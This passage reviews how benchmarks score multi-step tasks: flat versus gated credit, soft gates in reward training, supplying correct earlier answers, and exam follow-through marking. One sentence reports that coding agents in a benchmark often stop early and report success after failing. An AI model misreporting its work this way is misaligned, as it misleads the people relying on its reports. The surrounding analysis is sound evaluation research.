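Graph Credit, the benchmark's gated score for a task, is the average of c over the task's changes. In one task, GLM-5.2 rewrote a shared utility and then updated two components that rely on it. It passed 4 of 6 tests for the utility, 5 of 6 for the first component and 2 of 6 for the second. The cap lowers the first component's credit from 0.83 to 0.67 and leaves the second at 0.33, so the task scores 55.6% instead of 61.1%. Multiplying, as *Mr.LHDR* does, would give 48.1%, because each imperfect prerequisite further reduces the credit for changes that rely on it. The two rules give the same score when every result is simply right or wrong.

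Eight models each attempted the tasks in two scaffolds, Cline and OpenCode, which are programs that let a model read files and run commands. Flat credit exceeded gated credit by 7.2 to 16.8 points, with an average of 10.5. The gap was larger in Cline (12.2 points) than in OpenCode (8.6), which *WEAVE* attributes to a more exploratory style of work in Cline. A simpler explanation is that agents in Cline passed far more tests, so they had more credit to lose. As a share of flat credit, the loss was smaller in Cline (about 26%) than in OpenCode (about 32%).

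The order of the systems again hardly changes. Gating reverses 4 of 120 pairs, all of them near the bottom of the table. Individual tasks can change much more, and in 8% of runs the gap exceeded 30 points. These four rows come from the full table:

| Model and scaffold | Fully solved | Flat | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Cline | 48.7 | 64.4 | 50.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6, Cline | 37.3 | 69.1 | 57.2 |
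| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Cline | 34.3 | 58.1 | 41.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenCode | 30.3 | 24.9 | 15.8 |

The last row should be impossible if all three columns are averages over the same tasks. A fully solved task passes every test, so it scores 100% under both partial rules, and neither partial score can be lower than the share of tasks fully solved. But gated credit is lower than that share in 9 of the 16 rows, and flat credit is lower in 5.

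Neither the main text nor the appendix explains this. The reason can't be that the partial scores leave out tests the builders could not assign to a single change, because a solved task passes all the remaining tests too. Perhaps the partial scores cover only unsolved tasks, which would fit the paper's description of gated credit as a diagnostic for those tasks. The gap over all 300 tasks would then average about 7 points instead of 10.5. Until the builders clear this up, it is safer not to compare the first column with the other two.

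The gap also reflects how the two scores weight changes. Flat credit counts tests, so a change with more tests weighs more, whereas gated credit weights every change equally. In another example from *WEAVE*, Claude Opus 4.7 passed all 7 tests for the two later changes in a task and none of the 5 tests for the two earlier ones. Its flat credit was 58.3% and its gated credit was zero. If the four changes had equal weight, flat credit would have been 50%, so the gate accounts for 50 points of this gap and the weighting for the other 8.3.

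Across 4,800 runs, the gated score had a rank correlation of 0.82 with fully solving the task, compared with 0.69 for flat credit. This is weaker evidence for gating than it seems, because solved tasks score 100% under either rule, so removing credit from unsolved tasks tends to separate the two groups better. A rule that gave every unsolved task zero would have the highest correlation, but it would be useless for measuring partial progress.

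### Softer gates in training

Lv and colleagues used gates for a different purpose, to combine a judge model's scores on a list of weighted criteria into a training reward. Their method, GEAR, usually reduces the credit for a criterion whose prerequisite failed instead of cancelling it. If p is the judge's score for a criterion, between 0 and 1, the adjusted score q is

q = p × [q₁ + (1 − q₁)λ₁] × [q₂ + (1 − q₂)λ₂] × …

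with one bracket for each direct prerequisite. The retention factor λ is the share of credit that survives when the prerequisite fails completely: 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for one that decides whether the later criterion applies. The reward is the weighted sum of the q values divided by the sum of the positive weights (penalties have negative weights). If every λ is 1, the result is flat scoring. If every λ is 0 and the judge gives only ones and zeros, the result is gated scoring.

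System R fails the first two questions of every chain and passes the last two. With a factor of 0.2 and a graph in which each question depends directly only on the one before it, R earns nothing for the first two questions and keeps 0.2 of the credit for the third. The fourth depends on a question with a q of 0.2, so it keeps 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. R therefore scores 0.56 out of 4, or 14%, while P and Q stay at 50%.

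This score depends on how the designer draws the graph. If arrows run from every question to all later ones, R drops to 1.2%, because each failed prerequisite reduces the credit separately. Under full gating, the extra arrows make no difference.

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B three times each with flat, hard-gated and soft-gated rewards, and a separate, larger judge scored the results on medical, writing and legal tasks. The average scores were 66.4 for flat rewards, 64.0 for hard gates and 72.6 for soft gates. Llama-3.1-8B showed almost the same pattern (66.6, 64.1 and 73.9). The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.7 points, so these differences are too large to be training noise.

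Hard gates probably did worse because they amplify the mistakes of the judge, which was a small model during training. On human-labelled cases, hard gates kept 23% of the deserved later credit, while soft gates kept 65% and still removed almost nine-tenths of the undeserved credit. Making the soft gates much stricter also lowered the average for Qwen, which fell to 68.0 when each retention factor was raised to the fourth power, so that 0.6 became 0.13 and 0.2 became 0.0016.

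Writing the prerequisites into the wording of the later criteria, while keeping flat rewards, raised Qwen's score from 66.4 to 69.9. That is more than half of the gain from gating, which raised the score to 72.6.

All of this evidence is about training rewards, not measurement. A reward is good if the model trained on it turns out well, so a factor of 0.2 needs no other justification. A benchmark's reader needs to know what a score means, but R's 14% isn't a share of anything R did.

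*WEAVE* also includes a training experiment in which hard caps did help. A model with 4 billion parameters fully solved 12.7% of tasks when trained with gated credit in the reward and 11.0% without it. The difference is about five tasks out of 300, so it's weak evidence, but it fits the idea that strict gates work better when tests do the grading than when a fallible judge does.

### When a gate changes a score

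Flat and gated scoring give different credit for a step only when the system passes that step after failing an earlier one it depends on. Leaving aside differences in weighting, the gap between the two scores therefore measures how often this happens.

This helps explain the small gaps in *Mr.LHDR*. Across all 25 systems, responses failed 48.8% of the conclusions in the first third of the graph, 55.3% in the middle third and 69.3% in the last. Failures are already concentrated late in the graph, where a gate would have removed credit. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove that the early failures caused the later ones.

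A later success after an earlier failure can have at least four causes, and only the first is a good reason to withhold credit.

Success on later steps may be unearned. In the task where Claude Opus 4.7 got 58.3% under flat scoring and zero under gated scoring, the agent had to add a column to a database, make it available to the program, and then use it in two places. It wrote only the code that uses the column. The tests for that code passed because they ran on a mock, a stand-in for the real database. The feature would not work, so zero is a reasonable score for someone who wants to use it. The code the agent did write may still be good, and a tester interested in that skill would want to give credit for it.

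The system may also have found another valid route. A programmer can repair a bug without knowing its cause, and a researcher can reach the right museum without identifying the aircraft it displays. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot represent alternative routes. To exclude these routes, *Mr.LHDR* requires every conclusion to be necessary for the answer. Each finished question was also given to a model with web access, and was rewritten or rejected if a single response found the answer or a direct route to it. This check catches shortcuts to the final answer but could miss a shortcut to an intermediate conclusion.

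A third cause is an error by the judge. One question in *Mr.LHDR* starts from a picture of an iPhone and leads through its titanium frame to an aircraft, then to a museum in Dallas and the Smithsonian Institution. o4-mini Deep Research mistook the phone for a Samsung and failed the first seven of eleven conclusions, but the judge gave it credit for the next two. The first credit, for concluding that the Dallas museum belongs to the Smithsonian's affiliates programme, was a mistake because the response had named a different museum. The second was for concluding that the programme is part of the Smithsonian, which is true and fairly easy to guess from the wording of the question. If the arrows follow the listed order, the gate removes both credits and the score falls from 18% to zero.

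In that case the gate corrected the judge's error, but it can also increase the effect of an error on the score. Suppose a response states all 12 conclusions of a straight chain and the judge wrongly rejects one of them at random. The flat score falls by 8 points, and the gated score falls by an average of 54.

The Penguin question shows that a good response can be two omissions away from such a drop. The judge credited GPT-5.5 with all 12 conclusions, although its response omits the year Penguin was founded and the designer who changed the logo, both of which are on the checklist. A judge that applied the benchmark's rule requiring complete statements would reject two conclusions, making the flat score 83%. Each rejected conclusion is near the start of a branch, so if the graph follows the branches as listed, only the first conclusion would keep its credit, and the gated score would be 8%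 even though the final answer is right.

The choice of judge affects gated scores more than flat ones. In one experiment, 12 judges scored the same set of responses, which a model had written with and without the question's image. Depending on the judge, the image raised the model's score by 9.5 to 13.8 points on the flat checklist and by 7.3 to 16.6 points on the gated one. The benchmark's usual judge, whose verdicts nobody checked against human ones, agreed with the pooled verdict of ten other models on 97.1% of final answers but only 86.6% of conclusions.

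The fourth possible cause is wrong arrows. *WEAVE* links two changes if they touch enough of the same functions, settings or software packages, and points the arrow from the earlier change to the later one, but two changes can share code without either needing the other. In a test on 30 projects, experts confirmed only 38% of the method's 50 highest-scoring links as dependencies. The benchmark's own graphs went through further filters, so their error rate may differ, but wrong arrows probably account for some of the 10.5-point gap. The arrows in the training study look more accurate. Two annotators checked 180 of them and found 91.7% valid, though this check couldn't detect missing arrows.

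The size of a gap doesn't show which of these causes produced it. To find out, someone would have to read a sample of the responses in which a later step succeeded after an earlier one failed, and count how often each cause occurs. Neither benchmark reports such a count.

### Why shuffling should not close the gap

*WEAVE* includes a control meant to show that the arrows in its task graphs matter. The researchers kept each graph's shape but randomly assigned the changes to its positions, then averaged the gated score over ten shuffles. The gap between flat and gated credit fell from 10.5 points to 1.6. The researchers conclude that the original gap reflects real violations of dependencies.

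One might instead expect shuffling to widen the gap, because if the arrows are right, an agent that fails an early change should usually fail the later ones too. Its successes then come first, where the gate removes no credit, and shuffling moves some of them behind failures. System Q, with results of 1100 in each chain, has no gap in the true order, but shuffling produces an average gap of 33 points. For R, with 0011, shuffling reduces the gap from 50 points to the same average of 33.

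A gap that shrinks under shuffling therefore means that successes follow failures more often than by chance. True dependencies would not usually produce this pattern, but it could arise if many later tests run on mocks, later changes tend to be easier, or many of the dependency arrows are wrong.

Even so, a straight chain could not lose that much of its gap. Suppose that k of n changes pass and at least one fails. The gap is largest when a failure comes first, and it is then k/n. In a random order, the average number of passes before the first failure is k/(n − k + 1), which leaves an average gap of

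(k/n) × (n − k)/(n − k + 1)

The second fraction is smallest, at one half, when exactly one change fails. So in a straight chain, shuffling keeps at least half of any gap on average. This also holds when changes pass only some of their tests, because the same argument applies separately at each level of credit.

Shuffling can shrink the gap more in graphs of other shapes. If four changes all depend on a fifth, and only the fifth fails, the gap is 80 points and shuffling cuts it to 16 on average. But only 13% of the benchmark's graphs have this fan shape, while 44% are straight chains. The overall average gap could fall from 10.5 points to 1.6 only if the chains contributed at most 3.2 of the original points and the other graphs lost nearly all of their gap. That's possible but hard to believe, and the paper doesn't break the result down by shape. Until someone repeats the calculation from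 the raw test results, the shuffle is poor evidence that the arrows are right.

Lv and colleagues ran a similar control that is easier to interpret. They rewired the graph's arrows at random, trained Qwen with the resulting rewards, and scored the trained model in the usual way. It averaged 65.6, compared with 66.4 for flat rewards and 72.6 for the real graph. Because the final scores didn't depend on the arrows, a bad graph could show up as a worse model. A benchmark could test its own graph similarly, by checking whether gated or flat scores better predict an outcome measured without the graph, such as whether a project's developers would accept the patch.

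## Testing each step with the correct earlier answer or with the system's own

A scoring rule applies to answers a system has already given, so it cannot show how the system would have done on a later step if it had got the earlier ones right. To find that out, a tester has to give the system the correct earlier answers and run the test again.

### What each run measures

In both the own-answer run and the supplied-answer run, the system gets the questions one at a time. The runs differ only in whether the system works from its own earlier answers or from correct ones. Testers also use a whole-problem run, in which the system gets all the questions at once and answers them in a single response.

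The whole-problem run most closely resembles a user pasting in a long problem, but later questions can hint at earlier answers. For example, a code reviewer who can see "On which line?" may guess that there is a bug. The own-answer run hides the later questions and measures how well the system works through the steps without help. The supplied-answer run measures skill at each step separately from earlier mistakes.

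The gap between the supplied-answer and own-answer scores is the cost of inherited errors. At a given step, let w be the share of cases in which the system arrives with a wrong earlier answer. In those cases, let s be its success rate if the tester supplies the correct answer, and o its success rate from its own wrong one. In all other cases the system has a correct earlier answer in both runs, so they contribute nothing to the gap:

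gap = w × (s − o)

In the falling ball problem, students calculate a speed and then use it to calculate an energy. Suppose 30 of 100 students get the speed wrong. Of those 30, 80% would find the right energy from the correct speed, but only 10% find it from their own. Across all 100 students, the gap between the two energy scores is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percentage points. The gap would be the same if 60 students got the speed wrong and their success rate fell by only 35 points. A tester should therefore report the error rate on the earlier step along with the gap.

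The formula assumes that supplying a correct answer has no effect except to replace a wrong one. Testers can check part of this without extra testing by comparing the two runs' scores on the first question. No earlier answer exists at that point, so the scores should be the same, apart from chance.

### Three runs on the same chemistry problems

Guo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *ChemArgus*, used all three runs with a single grading scheme. Each of their competition-level chemistry problems is a chain of subquestions with a shared background, and the score is the share of marking points earned. These are the results, in per cent, for the seven models that received the problems with their images:

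| Model | Whole problem | Own answers | Supplied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8 | 59.4 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.5 | 58.5 | 60.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 29.3 | 31.2 | 34.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 27.5 | 30.6 | 31.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 23.2 | 28.8 | 30.4 |

When defining the runs, Guo and colleagues attribute the gap between the whole-problem and own-answer scores to error propagation, and the gap between the own-answer and supplied-answer scores to "integration burden", the difficulty of handling all the parts of a long problem together. But their introduction implies the reverse, because it says the supplied-answer run is the one that removes error propagation.

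The introduction is right, because a model that answers everything in one response still builds later answers on earlier ones, so it inherits its mistakes in the whole-problem run too. If only the own-answer run suffered from inherited mistakes, it should score lower than the whole-problem run. Guo and colleagues tested 25 combinations of model and input type, and the own-answer run did not score lower in any of them. On average it scored 3.7 points higher.

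Something else must explain those 3.7 points. A model that answers one subquestion at a time can reason about each one separately and has less to keep track of. *ChemArgus* has no run that tests these possible explanations separately.

The smaller gap, between own and supplied answers, measures the effect of inherited errors and averages a surprisingly low 1.6 points. GPT-5.6-Sol loses about 70% of the points in the own-answer run, so it must often carry a mistake forward, yet the correct answers raise its score by only 1.6 points. Perhaps many subquestions depend little on the earlier ones. The supplied answers may also have contained too little information to help. According to one description of the run, the model receives the result of every preceding subquestion, but according to another, it receives only the latest result and answers in isolation. In the second version, the model also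 loses its own correct work on older subquestions, which would make inherited errors look less harmful than they are. The scores have no error bars, so a gap of a point or two for a single model could be noise.

### A collapse that starts too early

*ASCENT* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical diagnosis, reports a far larger gap. It splits exam questions about patients into the stages of a consultation, such as the patient's account, the physical examination and the laboratory results. After each stage, the model names the disorders it suspects, which doctors call an impression. The score is F1, which combines the share of the model's suggestions that are right with the share of the reference diagnoses it found.

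OpenAI's o3-mini did well when it saw the correct earlier impressions and very badly when it saw its own:

| Step | Supplied impressions | Own impressions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.00 |

In the first row, F1 at step 1 falls by 0.52 between the two runs, and inherited errors cannot be the reason. Before step 1 the model has only the patient's main complaint, and the dataset defines no impression for that stage, so both runs should show the model the same thing. The drop is therefore a problem for Choi and colleagues' conclusion that error propagation is a fundamental obstacle to clinical use.

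The appendix on this experiment describes the judge as the standard one and mentions only one change, replacing the correct earlier impression with the model's own. Other differences are possible, but some don't explain the first row. The supplied-answer run includes the physicians' reasons for each earlier impression, while a model asked only for impressions would have no written reasons to carry forward. But F1 also fell from 0.69 to 0.09 overall when the model wrote out its reasons. If the own-answer run dropped the earlier findings from the prompt, later steps would score lower, but step 1 would lose only a short complaint that the patient's account largely repeats. A change in the prompt's format, a fault in extracting the answers, or a mismatch between answers and reference steps would explain the first row better, because each could lower the score from the start.

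Another experiment in the same paper makes the collapse hard to believe. On 75 cases, Choi and colleagues replaced the latest correct impression with a faulty one. The F1 of o3-mini was 0.67 with the correct impression, 0.65 with an unrelated diagnosis and 0.62 with one that was too specific. Step 2 has only one earlier impression, so getting it wrong should lower the score by a few hundredths, but the table shows a drop of 0.64.

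The paper also reports that o3-mini gave a wrong impression in 275 of 305 cases and never recovered from any of them. But the 305 cases are individual steps, not patients. The full dataset has 3,078 steps from 1,238 exam questions, and the test set contains a tenth of those questions, so it covers only about 124 patients. The 275 are probably all the wrong answers at any step, which would match an overall F1 of 0.10. Many of those answers have no later step where the model could recover.

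Inherited errors may still matter a great deal for some models. Choi and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-32B on their data, and its F1 was 0.63 after an unrelated earlier diagnosis but only 0.15 after one that was too broad. It apparently ignored the obviously wrong diagnosis but relied on the overly broad one. This is better evidence than the comparison of the two runs, because the experimenters changed one thing and said what it was. The fall from 0.82 to 0.03 can't be used to estimate how much inherited errors lower scores until someone explains the result at step 1.

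### When the last step is simply harder

Errors often become more common towards the end of a chain, but a supplied-answer run is needed to tell whether they accumulate, as *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows. The benchmark has 967 questions of four steps each. One asks which political party in the home country of the playwright who wrote *Candida* was founded as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose three people from seven. The steps are to identify Bernard Shaw, then Ireland, then calculate 35, then find Fine Gael, the party founded in 1933.

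When models answered without writing out their reasoning, they got step 4 wrong 33.0% of the time in the own-answer run. With correct earlier answers, they still got it wrong 28.3% of the time, far more often than they got the earlier steps wrong. Inherited errors therefore account for 4.7 percentage points, or about a seventh of the failures at step 4, and the rest come from the difficulty of the step itself.

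The 4.7-point loss is an average over all chains, most of which reach step 4 without an inherited error, so the loss is larger in the chains that have one. The step scores of three of the models suggest that roughly a third of chains reach step 4 with at least one mistake, if mistakes are independent. Dividing 4.7 by a third gives an average loss of about 14 points in those chains.

Even that is probably lower than it would be with open questions, because the steps are multiple-choice and the options can reveal an earlier mistake. If a model has answered that Shaw's country is the United Kingdom, the options at step 4 include Fine Gael, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin, which can indicate to it that the question is about Ireland.

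### Building on code

In programming, the earlier answer is often code that the later step has to call or extend. *SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) divides 80 research problems into 338 subproblems, each asking for a function, and lets testers carry forward either the model's own functions or correct ones. The standard setting uses the model's own. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 26.0% of the subproblems and 4.6% of the whole problems.

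Tian and colleagues also ran three models with correct earlier code. Success generally rose with the number of correct solutions supplied, though it dipped at seven and declined after nine. These results do not measure how much inherited errors lower success, because every run used correct earlier code. The subproblems with six predecessors are also different from those with one, and Tian and colleagues point out that the earlier solutions act as worked examples. To measure the effect of inherited errors, a tester would have to run the same subproblems with correct earlier code and again with the model's own.

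Replacing the agent's code with a reference solution also changes both whether the code is correct and who wrote it. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) separated these effects in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, using 280 chains of 20 requests made from the histories of 140 Python projects. They gave agents the same later request on top of the developers' code and on top of the agent's own code after it had passed hidden tests for every earlier request. When the code was correct, who wrote it made little difference. Across eleven models, success was about one point lower on the agent's own code, and the difference ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher.

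Earlier mistakes had a much larger effect. When an agent failed a request without noticing, its failure rate on the next request rose by an average of 18 percentage points, nearly tripling. Cuadron and Gupta counted only failures of the new request's own tests, so the increase does not come from counting the old mistake twice.

Part of this difference comes from difficulty, because the requests that follow a failure tend to be harder. Cuadron and Gupta therefore also ran the same requests starting from the developers' code at that point in the project. The agents then failed 9 to 19 points less often, depending on the model. This is the better estimate of how much inherited errors increase failures, and it is much larger than the gaps in the chemistry and four-step questions. This is probably because code has to run, so a faulty function can break whatever calls it, whereas a model answering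 a chemistry question can work around a doubtful earlier result.

Other coding benchmarks show broadly similar results. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) reports that agents can often follow an instruction when they start from a reference solution but fail the same instruction when they start from the workspace they built up in earlier steps. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents take one codebase through 5 to 15 dependent steps. They often pass individual steps but rarely finish a whole task, and when they fail, they often stop early and report success.

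*SWE-Residual* (2026) proposes "acceptance bias" as an explanation for failures after an agent takes over existing work. The agent infers what remains to be done from that work without checking it against the original request. It may then fail even if the new code it writes is good.

A tester who can run the system only on its own earlier answers can still learn where faults began by classifying the failures. *FeatureArc* (2026) labels each defect as carried forward from an earlier stage or introduced by a later edit. These labels don't show whether the agent would have passed the later stage if it had started from correct code.

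### Errors passed between agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents that read what others have written, so one agent's mistake becomes another's input. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in such systems to see how far the errors spread. They tested three Qwen models in six arrangements, including a simple sequence, a debate and a vote, on questions that require facts from several documents.

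A factual error in the input shared by all the agents lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points, averaged over the six arrangements, while an error given to a single agent lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. The single-agent figure is the better measure of propagation, because an error in the shared input reaches every agent without any of them passing it on. The small drop suggests that the other agents usually outvote, correct or ignore the misinformed one.

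Planted errors make the comparison clean because the experimenter decides which cases receive one. A system's own errors occur more often on hard questions and are plausible enough for the model to produce. If all the agents run on the same model, they may find one another's natural mistakes harder to spot than planted ones. Comparing own-answer runs with supplied-answer runs would include this effect, which an experiment with planted errors would miss.

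### What else changes when the tester supplies the answer

A correct earlier answer can reveal how to do the next step. In the code-review chain, the greatest-common-divisor program has a bug because the remainder is in the wrong position, and a reviewer who is told this needs hardly any skill to propose moving it. Supplied code can also reveal too much, since a reference function can show a model which method, conventions and style the tests expect. Testers can limit this by supplying only what the next step needs, such as the value of the speed without its derivation, or a function that the model can call but not read.

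The supplied answers also have to be right. For *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had specialists audit the *SciCode* test problems. They found 192 defects, affecting 155 of 287 subproblems, that caused tests to reject correct solutions. After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 58.2% to 98.3% of subproblems, and from 23.4% to 92.2% of whole problems. Of the defects, 33 were wrong reference answers and 77 were conventions, such as the choice of a sign, that the question didn't specify. In a supplied-answer run, a wrong reference function would pass its error on to every model. A correct reference function that follows an unstated convention could be incompatible with a model's correct code.

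According to the audit, later steps can call the reference functions, whereas the standard setting in 2024 carried forward the model's own functions. A *SciCode* score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says which setting was used.

Even an irrelevant earlier answer can be associated with a large change in the score. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, paired 250 mathematics problems with 250 unrelated ones, so the answer to the first problem in each pair was useless for solving the second. Four DeepSeek models solved the second problem 36.2% of the time when given nothing about the first, 57.2% when given an answer to it, and 58.3% when given an answer and the reasoning behind it.

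The 21-point difference can't come from having a correct input, because the second problem doesn't use the first answer. The instructions in the prompts also differed, and that may explain much of it. The difference is still larger than most of the gaps between own-answer and supplied-answer runs described above. Other testers could use a similar experiment as a placebo test, supplying the answer to an unrelated question in the same format and checking whether the score changes. If it does, inherited errors may not explain the whole gap in the real test.

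An earlier mistake might also hurt later answers just because the model can see it. Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Sinha and colleagues (2025), who altered the record of earlier errors that a model saw. Earlier mistakes impaired the model's later reasoning, though less so when the model could think before answering. If so, a model tested with its own earlier answers can do worse both because it uses a wrong input and because it sees its past errors. Supplying correct answers removes both effects, so they can't be separated using only the score gap between the two kinds of run.

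Supplying the correct earlier answers also prevents a system from noticing and repairing its own mistakes. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, agents completed an average of 51% of chains when judged by the final state of the code, but only 39% without failing a request or breaking an earlier test along the way. The difference is the share of chains in which agents made mistakes but fixed them by the end.

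Without being told of a failure, the agents fixed between 8% and 30% of newly failing tests during the next request, depending on the model. After a single message that verification had failed, with no details, they fixed between 28% and 60%. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, it failed the next request no more often than if the mistake had never happened. To test how well an agent repairs its own mistakes, a tester can send such a message instead of the correct answer, so that the agent has to find the fix itself.

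Finally, supplying an answer puts the system in a state it would not have reached. This helps a tester measure skill at a step, but the result is a poor guide to how the system performs unaided. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) makes a related objection for code. An agent's early design may pass every test and still be awkward to extend. If a tester replaces that design with a reference solution, the problems it would have caused later never appear. Benchmarks of gradual decline in code quality therefore have to make the agent keep building on its own code.

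### Returning everyone to the same point

PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, used a compromise between the two stepwise runs when it tested collaborative problem solving in 2015. Pupils worked on screen with simulated partners, mostly by choosing messages from a list, and the test scored their choices as separate items. In one published task, a pupil and two simulated classmates prepare for a contest about an invented country, Xandar.

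If a pupil made a poor choice, the simulated partners moved the task on anyway, for example by suggesting the plan the pupil should have suggested, so the next item began from the same situation for everybody. The pupil lost credit for the poor choice but did not face a harder test afterwards, and scores on later items were therefore comparable between pupils.

In an ordinary supplied-answer run, the system may never attempt the earlier step in the same sitting, but in the PISA design the pupil always tries a step before it is corrected as part of the story. One PISA sitting therefore gives a result for every step, and each step starts from a correct state. The drawbacks are that pupils see a good move demonstrated and never have to rescue a collaboration that has gone wrong, which is surely part of collaborating well.

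A tester of AI agents could do the same by grading each attempt and replacing any failed one with a reference solution before the next request. The tester would also have to decide whether to leave the failed attempt in the agent's conversation history. Unlike a pupil, who remembers having chosen badly, an agent can start each step in a fresh conversation. If seeing earlier mistakes does impair later reasoning, only a fresh conversation gives every agent the same starting point.

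## Marking steps that follow correctly from an earlier mistake

Supplying the correct earlier answers requires a second run of the test. With follow-through credit, a marker can get some of the same information from a single run by checking whether each later answer follows from the candidate's own earlier answer, even if that earlier answer is wrong.

Suppose a rule f turns the answer to part (a) into the answer to part (b). An ordinary marker compares the candidate's answer to (b) with f(correct a), while a marker who gives follow-through credit compares it with f(candidate's a).

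### One slip in a three-part calculation

The falling-ball problem, in which a half-kilogram ball drops 20 metres, shows the effect on marks. Students calculate the speed on landing in part (a) and the kinetic energy in part (b). Suppose a new part (c) requires them to calculate the average power if the ground absorbs that energy in 0.1 seconds. A student correctly writes v² = 2 × 10 × 20 but works this out as 100 instead of 400, which gives a speed of 10 metres per second. The student does everything after that correctly.

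Each part has three marks, for choosing the formula, putting in the right numbers and getting the answer.

| Part | Student's answer | Correct answer | Marks without follow-through | Marks with follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Speed | 10 m/s | 20 m/s | 2 | 2 |
| (b) Energy | 25 J | 100 J | 1 | 3 |
| (c) Power | 250 W | 1,000 W | 1 | 3 |
| Total | | | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

If the marker looks only at final answers, the student gets 0 out of 3 under both flat and gated scoring, because all three answers are wrong. With follow-through credit, the student gets 2 out of 3, because two of the answers follow correctly from an earlier mistake and so count as right.

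The rule is meant to avoid penalising a learner more than once for the same mistake, according to Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers*. Cambridge allows the rule only for marks that the mark scheme labels "e.c.f." ("error carried forward").

Giving full marks to steps that follow correctly from an earlier mistake can be generous. SQA's *Physics* (2022), a set of marking principles for Scottish school exams, gives the example of a 450-kilogram car that accelerates from rest to 15 metres per second in 9 seconds. A candidate divides by 5 instead of 9 and gets 1 mark out of 3 for the acceleration. The candidate then uses the wrong acceleration to calculate a force of 1,400 newtons, instead of the correct 750, and gets all 3 marks. The candidate scores 4 out of 6 in total, although both answers are far too high.

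### The limits that exam boards set

An early mistake can make the rest of a question too easy. If the student with the falling ball had written a speed of zero, the energy and power would also be zero, and working them out would show very little. International Baccalaureate's *Mathematics* (2025), the marking instructions for a higher-level paper, tells examiners to give fewer follow-through marks when an error makes the question much simpler, and to withhold the final mark if the error leads to an impossible value, such as a probability above 1. If the question states a result and asks the candidate to prove it, the candidate must use that result in later parts.

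Follow-through credit generally applies between parts of a question, not within them. Once a candidate makes an error within a part, the International Baccalaureate gives no more accuracy marks in that part for work that uses the error, although method marks are still available. The way an examiner divides a question into parts can therefore change the score. In another SQA example, a candidate uses the wrong radius for the Earth when working out the distance of the International Space Station from the Earth's centre. The candidate gets 1 mark out of 3 for the gravitational field strength, then uses that distance again for the gravitational potential and gets another 1 out of 3. The SQA gives no follow-through credit for the wrong distance because it was only an intermediate value. If the paper had asked for the distance in a separate part, both later answers could have earned full marks.

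Markers also need a policy for right answers that don't match the candidate's earlier mistake. The student with the falling ball could have found the energy by multiplying mass, gravity and height (0.5 × 10 × 20 = 100 joules), without using the speed. A marker who checked only for consistency would reject this correct answer. The International Baccalaureate accepts such answers unless the question begins with "Hence", which means the candidate must use the earlier result.

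Examiners don't always have to recalculate. AQA's *A-level Physics Paper 3 Section A Mark scheme* (2023) lists the answers that certain slips would produce. In one question, candidates count the intervals between images of a moving ball and use the count to find its initial velocity. The expected count is 17, which gives 0.14 metres per second. The scheme also lists 0.48 for a count of 16 and −0.17 for a count of 18, as well as small variations from rounding the time. In a later question, a wrong current could be any number, so the examiner multiplies the candidate's own current by the voltage.

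### Letting a computer recalculate

Numbas, a system for online mathematics tests, does this recalculation automatically. Question writers store quantities as variables, and the software can replace one of them with the student's answer before calculating the expected answer to a later part. An example in Numbas' *Question parts* asks for the mean of a sample and then for a z-statistic, which the question defines as the sample mean minus the population mean, divided by the square root of the population variance. Suppose the population mean is 50, the variance is 16 and the correct sample mean is 58, so the correct z-statistic is 2. If a student answers 54 for the sample mean, the expected z-statistic becomes 1.

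This works only when the question author can write the later answer as a function of the earlier one. Numbas' *Adaptive marking based on answers to other question parts* states this limit and adds that the software cannot detect how the student made the mistake. It therefore marks an arithmetic slip and a complete misunderstanding the same way if they lead to the same number.

Question authors can also accept the original correct answer, in which case Numbas uses whichever method gives more credit. They can also take off marks whenever a student benefits from the recalculation. Numbas' *Adaptive marking* warns that a student could deliberately answer an earlier part in a way that makes the later part easy. In the z-statistic example, a student who enters 50 as the sample mean knows without any calculation that the next answer is 0.

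STACK, another mathematics testing system, can check algebra as well as numbers. In STACK's *Authoring quick start 7*, students differentiate x³ − 2x² + x, evaluate the derivative at x = 2, and find the tangent line there. The derivative is 3x² − 4x + 1, which equals 5 at x = 2. A student who forgets the final 1 but makes no further mistake will answer 4, and STACK can recognise that this follows from the student's own derivative. The teacher decides how many marks to give for it.

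With the settings in the guide, a student who has the wrong derivative but writes 5 gets nothing for the second part, because 5 doesn't follow from the first answer. The guide doesn't set up follow-through for the third part, so if the student who got 4 writes the consistent tangent y = 4x − 6, STACK still compares it with y = 5x − 8. Teachers have to program each link separately, which can be fiddly. In a STACK physics question that Matuszewski describes, students could write the potential energy as one term or two, so the marking procedure had to go through the terms of each answer to find the kinetic energy and give follow-through credit for it.

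### A physics survey marked for consistency

The Brief Electricity and Magnetism Assessment, a multiple-choice survey for university students, uses a version of follow-through credit. Its first three questions are about the forces between electric charges. A wrong answer to question 3 earns the point if it is the same as the student's answer to question 2. Ene and Webb (2019), in *A tale of two test setups*, examined how this rule and the placement of the questions affected results at Texas A&M University.

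These are the shares of students who earned the point at the start of the course:

| How students saw question 3 | Marked for consistency | Marked for correctness only |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after questions 1 and 2 | 0.696 | 0.558 |
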